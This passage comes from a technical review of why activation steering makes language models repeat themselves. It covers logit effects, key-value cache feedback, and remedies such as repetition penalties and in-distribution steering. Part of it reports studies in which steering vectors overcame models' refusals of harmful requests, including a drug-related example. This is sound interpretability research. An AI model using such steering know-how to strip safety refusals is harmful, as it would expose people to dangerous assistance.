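Steering adds α to the logit of "Eiffel" and 0.8α to that of "Tower", and leaves "is" unchanged. With greedy decoding, the output depends on α:

| α | Next word after "Eiffel" | Next word after "Tower" | Next word after "is" | Output | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tower | is | Eiffel | Eiffel Tower is Eiffel Tower is | 3 |
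| 5 | Tower | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel Tower Eiffel Tower | 2 |
| 25 | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel | 1 |

The loop's period changes at two steering strengths. Above 3, "Eiffel" becomes more likely than "is" after "Tower". Above 20, "Eiffel" also becomes more likely than "Tower" after "Eiffel". Between these strengths, the vector makes "Eiffel" more likely at every step, but the unsteered model gives "Tower" such a high probability after "Eiffel" that the two words still alternate. A short phrase loop therefore doesn't prove that the model is copying.

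The example loops even without steering, because any greedy rule with a fixed, short memory eventually repeats itself. In this example, steering changes which words are in the cycle and how many there are, but it does not explain why a model starts to loop.

A real language model can avoid such short cycles because its attention heads bring in information from further back. If strong steering weakens these heads, the model may behave more like the three-word one, with each token depending mainly on the one before it. If the vector also limits the model to k favored tokens, and each token depends only on the previous one, then the loop under greedy decoding can be at most k tokens long. As α rises, k should fall and the loops should get shorter, as the few published examples suggest.

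Sampling makes the loops in the example less stable. At a strength of 25, "Eiffel" follows itself with a probability of only 0.73, so the model would write "Tower" after about four copies on average. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would still allow "Tower" until the strength reached about 31, where the probability of "Eiffel" reaches 0.9. Without top-p, a run of "Eiffel" would have an even chance of lasting 200 words at a strength of about 48. A real transformer might never reach the probability this requires, because normalization limits how large the logits can become.

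### How steering and repetition can add up

Steering can also help to sustain a loop when it is too weak to dictate the next token by itself. As the section on low-entropy states explained, top-p sampling locks a position once the probability of the loop's next token reaches the threshold π. Chen and Wang calculated how subtracting a penalty from that token's logit raises this threshold. Steering that adds to the logit has the opposite effect. If it adds Δ to the loop token's logit and changes no others, an unsteered probability q becomes

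q′ = q e^Δ / (q e^Δ + 1 − q)

The position locks when q′ ≥ π. In terms of the unsteered probability, the condition is

q ≥ σ(logit(π) − Δ)

where logit(π) = log(π / (1 − π)) and σ is its inverse. Chen and Wang consider only penalties, so applying their result to steering is an inference, but the algebra is the same.

The last column of the next table shows how this could affect a loop that reinforces itself, assuming that the unsteered probability of the loop's next token is 0.20 after one copy, then 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.92 after further copies.

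| Amount added to the loop token's logit (Δ) | Unsteered probability needed to lock at top-p 0.9 | Copies needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1 |

An unsteered model would have four chances to leave this loop before it locked, while a model steered with a Δ of 3 would have only one. The locked loop would produce more copies, which could raise the unsteered probability above 0.90, after which the loop could continue even without the steering vector.

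*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes a similar approach to whole concepts, modeling steering in terms of the log-odds that a language model assigns to a concept over its opposite. In that kind of model, the more the text supports the concept, the less steering is needed.

The calculation assumes that steering changes only one logit and leaves self-reinforcement unchanged. In practice, a vector also raises the logits of competing tokens, so the relevant Δ is the loop token's gain relative to its alternatives. If steering weakens induction heads, each copy would raise the probability less than in an unsteered model, and the loop would need more copies than the table shows.

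### Why long phrases need another explanation

The direct effect explains single-token loops well, but in a phrase loop it can strengthen the repetition at one position and weaken it at another. Suppose a model is repeating "high-pressure, and" and the vector favors "pressure". This makes "pressure" more likely after the hyphen, but also more likely after "pressure", where the loop continues with a comma. If the comma has an unsteered probability of 0.95 and a second "pressure" has 0.02, adding 3 to the logit of "pressure" lowers the comma's probability to 0.69. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would then no longer always pick the comma. Adding 5 makes "pressure" the most likely next token, and greedy decoding would begin to repeat that word alone.

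A model that predicts each token from only the previous one also cannot repeat some phrases. In "the tower and the river and", "the" comes before "tower" the first time and "river" the second, so the model cannot predict both correctly. Adding the same vector at each step does not help. The model needs information from earlier tokens, which copying heads can provide. But each token in "high-pressure, and" has only one successor, so the loop that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in Qwen could occur without copying.

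The ordinary loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied typically had a period of about 25 tokens. A phrase of that length is likely to repeat a word or punctuation mark, with something different after it each time. If steered models produce verbatim loops like these, the direct effect cannot fully explain them. Researchers could check this in existing outputs by counting the loops in which the same token has two different successors.

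Researchers could also predict single-token loops before generating any text, by computing LN(v)Wᵀ and finding the token with the highest value. If the direct effect alone caused the Eiffel Tower vector's loop, that token would be "E". If it were another token, the later layers or the text must have contributed to the loop, because the steering was not strong enough for the direct effect to outweigh them.

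## How steered text and stored activations feed back into generation

Steering has the same direct effect at every step, whatever the model has written. But steering at one step also affects later steps, because the tokens the model chooses become part of the text it predicts from, and the vectors it computes under steering stay in memory. Either could keep a loop going after steering stops.

### What remains after a steered step

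Each token has a key, which an attention head uses to find it, and a value, which holds the information the head reads from it. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. *LoopGuard* (2026), a study of repetition loops in unsteered models, notes that the contents of the cache limit which past information can influence the next token.

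Suppose the software adds a vector at layer 15 of a 32-layer model while the model processes the word "Tower". The layers above compute their keys and values for that position from the shifted residual stream, and the cache stores them. If the software then stops steering, the word stays in the text and its altered keys and values stay in the cache. If someone instead copies the text into a new unsteered run, the model recomputes the keys and values without the vector, so the word is the only effect of steering that carries over.

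Researchers can therefore separate the two influences by choosing how to produce the text and the cache. In all four cases below, the steering vector is off when the model predicts the next token.

| | Ordinary text | Text written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cache computed without steering | Normal generation | Effect of the text alone |
| Cache computed with steering | Effect of the cache alone | Effect of both |

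### How much can build up in the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that steering every token lets small changes compound across layers and tokens until the text gets worse. They offer this as an intuition for why their own method, which edits the cache only once, should be more stable.

For a single attention head, the size of the build-up is easy to calculate if we ignore normalization and assume that steering does not change the attention weights w_i. Adding αv at a set of positions S then changes the head's output by

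α × (Σ w_i over the positions in S) × W_V v

where W_V is the matrix that turns a residual stream vector into a value. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use this relation to calculate how strongly one must steer a single position to match weaker steering at many. If the steered positions together receive 40% of the attention and the chosen one receives 8%, it needs five times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, the calculated strength gave the closest match of those they tried.

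Attention weights sum to one, so the change cannot exceed αW_V v, no matter how many tokens the software steers. The next table assumes a prompt of 50 unsteered tokens and a head that attends equally to every position.

| Steered tokens written so far | Share of attention on steered positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 500 | 91% |

The cache's contribution grows over the first few hundred tokens and then levels off. A model could therefore fail partway through an answer at a steering strength that causes no failure at the start.

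Attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. The layers below the steered one therefore never read altered keys or values, and for a given text, each new token reaches the steered layer with the same vector as in an unsteered run. The effect of steering can spread through the remaining layers, but it can return to the lower ones only through a generated token, which enters at the first layer. If the effect keeps growing over hundreds of tokens, the growth must at some point pass through the generated text.

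A vector added after the last layer does not change the cached keys and values, since no layer remains to compute them from it. If Srivastav added the vector to the final layer's output, as is common, the cache did not contribute to the failures at that layer.

### Steering that has already stopped

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the effect of the cache. They wrote the first exchange of a conversation in advance and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B process it while they added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as death or bread. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without steering, so only the cache could change the model's answer.

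Asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document on how such information could reach the model through the cache, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. With the most favorable of 24 prompts, the model often picked the injected concept from a list. It was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for bread or cats. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the probability of "yes".

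The cache therefore keeps specific information about the vector even when the model's answer does not reveal it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly notes that the effects of steering in this experiment may persist without the model recognizing them.

Injection changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but changed those to questions that often confuse the model by up to 25.8 points. A steered cache may therefore change uncertain predictions more easily than confident ones. If so, it would have more effect when a loop is starting than once the model is nearly certain of the next token. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured only the probabilities of a short answer, so their experiment could not produce a loop.

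Belitsky and colleagues changed the cache directly by adding vectors to the stored keys and values of a single position at the end of the prompt, in every layer, before generation began. They derived the vectors by comparing worked solutions with bare answers, aiming to make small models reason step by step. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions, but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics. Altering one position can evidently influence a whole answer, although once the model writes a different token, the changed text also affects what follows.

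Zhu and Zhu obtained lasting effects by steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, OLMo 3 7B received the steering vector at a single position, wrote "Sorry" and then refused a request for drug synthesis instructions. The word "Sorry" alone could explain the rest of the refusal, because answers that begin with it are usually refusals.

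Another of their results is harder to attribute to the text. Steering at the start influenced whether a model boxed its final answer to a mathematics problem, after it had written out all its reasoning. The cache seems more likely to have carried this effect, unless the reasoning already hints at the format. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments do not distinguish the two explanations. Recomputing the cache from the written reasoning just before the final answer would distinguish them.

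In these tests, the intended effect persisted more than the damage did after steering stopped. Steering OLMo for longer made it somewhat more likely to refuse harmful requests but further reduced its accuracy on a knowledge benchmark. However, for each duration, Zhu and Zhu chose a steering strength that preserved at least 80% of the model's original score, which avoided the range in which loops would be common.

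### Steering a random share of the tokens

If the effect of steering carries over from one token to the next, steering should still work when the vector is added at only some tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested this with Bernoulli sparse steering, which adds the vector at each token with probability p. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B to make their text less toxic, more fearful or sadder, using the same steering strength at every p.

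On Llama, steering half the tokens preserved more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma, the result depended on the goal:

| Probability of steering each token (p) | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

If each steered token added the same amount, p = 0.5 would give 56% of the effect at p = 0.9. Toxicity reduction reached 90% of its effect at p = 0.9, which looks like carry-over. But the score may also have hit a ceiling, since more steering cannot improve a text that is no longer toxic. Fear reached only 43%, so it shows no sign of carry-over.

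A variant of the method gives better evidence. For each text, it steers an opening block of tokens with probability p and otherwise steers nothing. With a block of 32 tokens and a p of 0.9, only 27% of Gemma's tokens received the vector, yet toxicity fell by 0.230, nearly as much as with steering throughout the text. The model mostly stayed non-toxic after steering stopped. Fear increased by only 0.070, so this effect either faded or never became strong.

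In toxicity-reduction experiments on Gemma, repetition and perplexity both rose with the share of steered tokens. This could mean that each application of the vector adds some repetition, or that the model has more steered text and more altered cache entries to build on. Examining individual loops would help distinguish these explanations, which average repetition scores cannot do. If each token is steered with probability p = 0.5, the chance that ten tokens in a row all receive the vector is about 0.1%. A loop that needs the vector for every token would therefore break almost at once, while one sustained by feedback could continue through the unsteered steps.

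The researchers also used three safeguards. They rescaled the steered residual stream to its original length, clamped its component along the steering direction to between 0 and 40, and applied a repetition penalty. When they turned all three off in some of the Gemma tests, perplexity rose from about 30 to 82 and repetition roughly tripled. The main results show a modest loss of fluency, but they were measured with the safeguards on.

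Clamping and the repetition penalty may also hide feedback, because both limit the influence of words the model has already written. Testing for feedback would require repeating the experiment without them, at steering strengths high enough to cause loops.

### Bad text without a steering vector

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, measured how bad text affects an unsteered model. For an art installation, they had Llama-3.2-3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output, 150 tokens at a time, while they steered it towards calm or stormy prose. Another language model judged whether each passage was degenerate. A passage counted as degenerate if it left the world of the story, stopped making sense, sounded like a chatbot talking to a user, or fell into a loop, such as one that repeated "Soft breeze blows across the deck of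 the launch".

The researchers then took sequences of ten consecutive passages from these runs and from unsteered ones. They collected 200 sequences for each number of degenerate passages, from none to ten, and had the model continue them without steering. The judge rated 82% of the continuations clean after ten clean passages, but only 28% after ten degenerate ones. The model processed the passages as ordinary text, so its cache should have held no activations from the steered runs.

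This is strong evidence that bad text leads to more bad text, but the drop partly reflects the broad definition of "degenerate". In one passage, the ship's chief mate walks through knee-deep snow. Even if the model continues that scene fluently, the judge should call the result degenerate because the story has left its setting. The model may just be keeping the story consistent, which is weak evidence about loops.

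Wei and colleagues rejected any continuation that a detector flagged and generated another, up to eight times. This raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points overall, but by only 5.3 points when most of the bad passages were incoherent. Incoherent text, which includes loops, may leave the model with few good continuations to sample, though the detector may also have worked less well on it.

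The model also entered this cycle without a steering vector, so feedback through the text alone can make a long output degenerate. In runs of 529 passages, the judge called 50% of the unsteered passages degenerate, compared with 65% under ordinary steering. In runs of 8,464 passages with a longer context, it called 79% to 92% of passages degenerate across steered and unsteered runs.

Strong steering can do as much damage within a single passage as ten degenerate passages do without steering. Wei and colleagues tested steering away from degeneration, starting from one degenerate passage. Without steering, 83% of the continuations were clean. When the added vector was half as long as the residual stream, only 10% were clean. In a separate test without steering, 28% were clean after ten degenerate passages, although the two tests used different starting texts.

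### Recovering from an off-topic opening

The damage from bad text may be easier to undo once steering stops. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked the model practical questions while steering it towards unrelated topics. For example, it answered a question about probability by describing body positions. They then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of such answers to the unsteered model, as if it had just written them, and let it continue.

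| | Explicitly started again | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given an off-topic opening | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

Successful restarts occurred in about 7% to 13% of the unsteered answers and in 1% to 1.5% of the steered ones. The off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, so the model does not have to detect the steering. Steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed. Turning off the steering helped, so the off-topic text alone did not keep the model off topic.

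However, the fresh run removed both the vector and the steered cache, so the experiment separates the effect of the text from their combined effect but doesn't show which of the two matters. The comparison is also imperfect because the steered model wrote its own openings, while the unsteered model received openings chosen for being off topic. The judge counted only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", so some of the other answers may have returned to the question without saying so.

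Loops may also be harder to leave than a wrong topic. An irrelevant paragraph conflicts with the question, which makes the model more likely to return to the subject. In a loop, each repetition makes another more likely, so a model that has already repeated itself several times might keep looping even after the vector and the steered cache are removed.

### Which loops feedback could explain

Feedback is a better explanation for a loop when the text gets worse for a while beforehand. The chatbot in *EnSToM* wrote only "More or" before it began repeating "initials", so there was almost no bad text to cause the loop. Altered cache entries could have contributed only if steering had already changed the entries for the prompt. Loops that start this early are more likely to come from the direct effect of steering or from a repetition feature that the vector activates.

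In these studies, feedback carried forward refusals, non-toxic language and stories set in the wrong place, so it does not specifically favor repetition. A bad passage becomes a verbatim loop only if something else in the model, such as induction heads, favors exact copies. The cache probably contributes less to phrase loops than the text does. The formula above suggests that steered entries mostly push later positions in one fixed direction, so, like the steering vector itself, they should be poorly suited to producing repeated phrases.

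Researchers could test all this on a steered model that has just started to loop, by continuing the same text in three ways:

1. If the loop continues only while the vector is on, the model still needs the vector's immediate effect.
2. If it also continues with the vector off and the old cache in place, but stops when the model recomputes the cache from the text, the altered cache entries sustain it.
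3. If it continues even with a recomputed cache, the text is enough.

None of the studies in this section ran this test on a loop. The result may depend on how many copies the model has already generated, so the test would have to start at different points in the loop. For example, a loop might still depend on the vector after two copies but continue from its own text alone after twenty.

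## What remedies reveal about the cause

Lowering the steering strength stops steered loops, but this result fits every explanation, so it does not help to choose between them. A remedy is more informative if it acts on only one possible cause. For example, a change that ends ordinary loops but not steered ones would suggest that the steering vector itself sustains the steered loops.

### Lower temperature and a repetition penalty

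The Eiffel Tower researcher tried several remedies at the steering strength that gave the best balance of grades. Replacing addition with clamping, which holds the Eiffel Tower feature at a fixed activity, made the model mention the tower more often but did not improve fluency. If the model had looped because each mention of the tower raised the feature's activity further, clamping should have helped, so this build-up was probably not the main cause of repetition at this strength.

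The researcher then lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. Repetition fell, fluency and instruction following improved, and the model still mentioned the tower. The penalty probably caused most of the improvement, because a lower temperature usually makes loops harder to leave. But the researcher made both changes together, so we can't separate their effects from this result.

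This kind of penalty divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by 1.1, or multiplies it by 1.1 if the logit is negative. The reduction is the same however often the token has appeared, so it is one of the capped penalties that Chen and Wang found weak against ordinary loops.

Suppose the loop's next token has a logit of 20 and its only competitor has not appeared yet. The table shows the probability that the loop continues for one more token.

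| Competitor's logit | No change | Temperature 0.5 | Penalty 1.1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

The lower temperature strengthens the loop in the second row, but not enough to cancel the penalty. In the first row, the penalty puts the competitor ahead, and the lower temperature then makes the model more likely to leave the loop. A lower temperature can also help before a loop starts, because the model picks fewer improbable tokens that might derail the text. Testing each change alone would show which of these effects mattered.

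However much each remedy contributed, a penalty this small can only work if the repeated tokens are not much more likely than the alternatives. That seems to have been true at this moderate strength. The test did not cover the higher strengths that produced "E E E E E", which the last row may describe better.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* used the same penalty, at a temperature of 0.1, as one of its three safeguards. Repetition still rose sharply once the steering strength passed a certain point. The study switched the safeguards on and off only as a group, so it does not show which one helped below that point.

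### How a penalty can hide a loop

A repetition penalty changes the logits after the model has computed them. It does not affect the steering vector or the attention heads, so the model may still score the repeated word as highly as before, even when the sampler picks a different one.

Lazaridis and colleagues found that a repetition penalty can damage the output of unsteered Gemma 4 models. With a penalty of 1.30, the E4B model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, and its code got steadily worse. The penalty made the command `writeln!` less likely because the model had already used it, so the model wrote the nonexistent `writable!` instead. The same penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not damage the code, and the larger 31B model wrote normal code even at 1.30.

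An Eiffel Tower model with a repetition penalty might similarly switch from "Eiffel" to misspellings of it. Its repetition score would improve, although the steering vector would still push it towards the same word.

Recording the probabilities before applying the penalty would help identify the cause. If self-reinforcement drives the loop, the repeated word's probability should fall, because the penalty stops copies from accumulating. If the direct effect of steering drives the loop, the probability should stay high, because that effect does not depend on copies. Neither steering study reports these probabilities.

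### Keeping activations within their normal range

Other remedies change the steering itself. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, chose a separate strength for each token and layer. They collected activations from prompts on which the model already showed the desired behavior. They then used the largest α that kept the steered activation within the range of those examples:

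d(h + αv) ≤ ε

The distance d is measured from the center of the examples, relative to how much they vary in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples lie. If no α satisfies the condition, the method uses the α that brings the activation closest to the center.

The experiments compared this method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier method that also adapts the strength to each token but does not limit the distance. Six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters generated up to 150 tokens with greedy decoding. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with strengths averaged over layers and tokens.

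| Steering goal | Average strength, in-distribution | Average strength, MERA | Perplexity, in-distribution | Perplexity, MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent details | 0.21 | 0.27 | 6.06 | 6.11 |
| Favor short-term rewards | 0.33 | 0.28 | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7.85 | 18.10 |

MERA's text collapsed only on harmful requests, where its average steering strength was more than twice that of Vogels and colleagues' in-distribution method. They attribute the collapse to the higher strength. If they are right, their method worked on those requests simply because it steered less.

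A fixed strength of 1 averaged 0.08 over layers and tokens, so a fixed strength of 1.5 should average roughly 0.12, the same as the in-distribution method on harmful requests. The fixed strength of 1.5 overcame 69% of refusals with a perplexity of 8.15, while the in-distribution method overcame 92% with a perplexity of 7.85. At about the same average strength, limiting the distance made steering more effective but hardly changed the perplexity.

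These results provide little evidence about loops, because the study reports no repetition score and a loop can have very low perplexity. Vogels and colleagues also varied the distance limit, but they report only how this affected steering success. The limit covers only the main directions, which account for 40% of the total variation.

The study includes one collapsed answer that looks like a loop. When MERA steered the model to comply with a request for help obtaining amphetamines, the model began "Here are some common" and soon kept returning to the word "here". "Here" is a typical first word of a compliant answer, and the researchers built the vector from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The vector's direct effect could therefore have favored "here" at every step, though nobody has checked this.

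### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to counteract system prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. Their methods first compute each token's projection, ρ = h · v, which measures how far its activation already lies along the unit steering vector v. A classifier supplies a boundary, m, between activations from good and bad replies. Tokens above the boundary receive no steering. One method moves every token below it to a fixed target, and the other moves the token across the boundary:

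h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m

With α at 1, this reflects activations below m across m. If m is 10, a token at 4 moves to 16 and a token at 9 moves to 11, while a token at 12 stays where it is.

The researchers tested these methods against uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token. A language model judged compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

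| Condition | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 81 | 94 |
| Dismissive system prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 |
| Uniform steering of prompt and reply | 78 | 87 |
| Uniform steering of the reply only | 62 | 93 |
| Fixed target, prompt and reply | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror image, prompt and reply | 71 | 95 |

Steering only the reply, a simple way to steer less, made the text more coherent but less compassionate. The mirror method scored higher than reply-only steering on both measures, so its advantage seems to come partly from which tokens it steers, although the comparison did not control for the total amount of steering. On honesty, the mirror method did worse than uniform steering, scoring 62 compared with 75, while both scored 89 for coherence.

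Stronger uniform steering towards compassion may also have caused loops. At coefficients of 4 and above, the average reply grew from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. The limit was 1,024, so most replies must have reached it or come close. The projection-based methods did not lengthen replies, and neither did uniform steering in Qwen3.6-27B.

The best evidence on repetition comes from 40 conversations in which the steered Llama model comforted a distressed user for ten turns. Under uniform steering, the share of repeated 4-grams within a single reply rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 by turn 9. The share rose less with the fixed-target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In the shorter conversations about honesty, it stayed below 0.05 with all three methods.

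Repetition under uniform steering more than quadrupled across turns, even though the vector and its strength stayed the same. The growing conversation must therefore have contributed, through its text or the stored activations. This is some of the clearest evidence that feedback increases repetition in steered models. But a score of 0.18 can reflect recurring stock phrases as well as loops, and changes in reply length could account for part of the rise.

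The projection-based methods may weaken this feedback. Once the model writes compassionate text, its activations tend to lie above the boundary, where these methods stop steering, whereas uniform steering keeps pushing them further.

### Restoring the length of the residual stream

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. If over-steering causes damage by making the stream too long, restoring the original length should help. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and steering three quarters of the way through the layers.

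Restoring the length after ordinary steering made little difference to perplexity. If the same is true of *A Coin Flip Per Token*, which also restored the length, most of the improvement there probably came from clamping or the repetition penalty.

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated the residual stream to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector v and scaled its length separately. The table shows the factor by which this raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia passages, so 1 means no change. The second column gives the length of αv that would produce the same cosine if added to a stream perpendicular to v.

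| Cosine with v | Equivalent length of αv, relative to the residual stream | 90% of original length | Original length | 120% of original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Direction matters far more than length. Perplexity rises steeply between cosines of 0.3 and 0.5. The Eiffel Tower answers began to degrade in the same range, when the steering vector was about half as long as the residual stream. This fits the earlier argument that strong steering drowns out the information about the text.

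At high cosines, keeping the steered vector at its original length was worse than letting it grow by 20%. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the steered concept. However, the next layer normalizes its input, so it receives the same vector whatever the original length. A longer vector might instead help by making the later layers' updates relatively smaller. Those layers work from a distorted input, so their updates may cause some of the damage.

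These perplexities measure how well the steered models predicted human text. The models also wrote 128-token continuations, but Aparin and Gaintseva scored these only for sentiment and toxicity, so the study does not show how often the models looped.

### Distance from normal or amount of steering?

Researchers often explain over-steering as pushing activations outside their normal region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its mathematical model but does not measure it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence for it. The researchers fitted a curved surface to the model's normal activations on tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday. Steering along this surface produced more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. The tasks were too simple to show whether steering along the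 surface also prevents loops.

Aparin and Gaintseva found evidence to the contrary in one test. They kept the length of the residual stream and its cosine with v fixed, and rotated the rest of the vector by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, even though the component along v was unchanged.

The rise was 32% to 43% when the rotation was in directions where activations normally vary most, and 15% to 21% when it was in random directions. A change in the first kind of direction is less unusual than an equally large change in a random one, yet it did more damage. This suggests that losing information about the text matters more than having unusual activations, although each range comes from only two experimental settings.

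The in-distribution and projection-based methods could therefore work by preserving that information, which weaker steering would also preserve. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing methods that change behavior equally and move activations equally far, but differ in how close the activations stay to normal. The comparison should measure how often the model loops as well as perplexity.

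### Random vectors as a control

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same length can show whether loops depend on the direction of steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) made this comparison for a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B-IT use analogies. The random vectors left the model's combined score at about 3.22 at strengths from 0 to 2, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94 at a strength of 1. But the analogy vector did not ruin the text at that strength either, so the test provides little evidence about over-steering.

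*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts. At a strength of 1.3, 94% of the output words were connectives, as in "So Therefore Then Let". Steering with random directions did not have this effect. The output looks like what the direct effect should produce when no single word dominates: a jumble of a few favored words.

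However, a random vector's failure to cause loops does not rule out the direct effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof implies that a strong enough random vector should also make the output independent of the text, but under sampling this can produce varied nonsense instead of a loop.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations of steered loops. "Partly measured" means the evidence comes from unsteered models, a few examples or a related experiment. No cell is marked "measured" because no one has yet tested these predictions directly on loops in over-steered models.

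| | Steering starts an ordinary loop | Direct effect of steering | Vector activates repetition features | Feedback from steered text or cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's period | Often a long phrase (partly measured) | One token or a short cycle (partly measured) | Any length (partly measured) | Any length, after the text has worsened (partly measured) |
| Entropy before onset | Can be high or low, then falls as copies accumulate (partly measured) | Already low if sampling produces the loop (untested) | Falls mainly once there is text to copy (untested) | Changes gradually as the text worsens (untested) |
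| Switching steering off mid-loop | Loop continues if there are enough copies (partly measured) | Loop stops (untested) | Loop weakens unless copying can sustain it (untested) | Loop continues, perhaps only with the old cache (partly measured) |
| Removing induction heads | Fewer loops (partly measured) | Little change (untested) | Fewer phrase loops if the features depend on the heads (untested) | Fewer exact loops, but the text stays poor (untested) |
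| Random vector of equal length | Also starts loops if it disrupts the text as much (partly measured) | Loops or varied nonsense at high strengths (partly measured) | Few loops (partly measured) | Loops if the text becomes equally poor (untested) |

A loop's period is the easiest property to check because it requires only existing outputs, but it does little to distinguish the explanations. A long repeated phrase is unlikely to come from the direct effect alone, but it is compatible with the other three explanations. Switching off the steering would be a more decisive test, especially soon after a loop starts, before the phrase has repeated many times.
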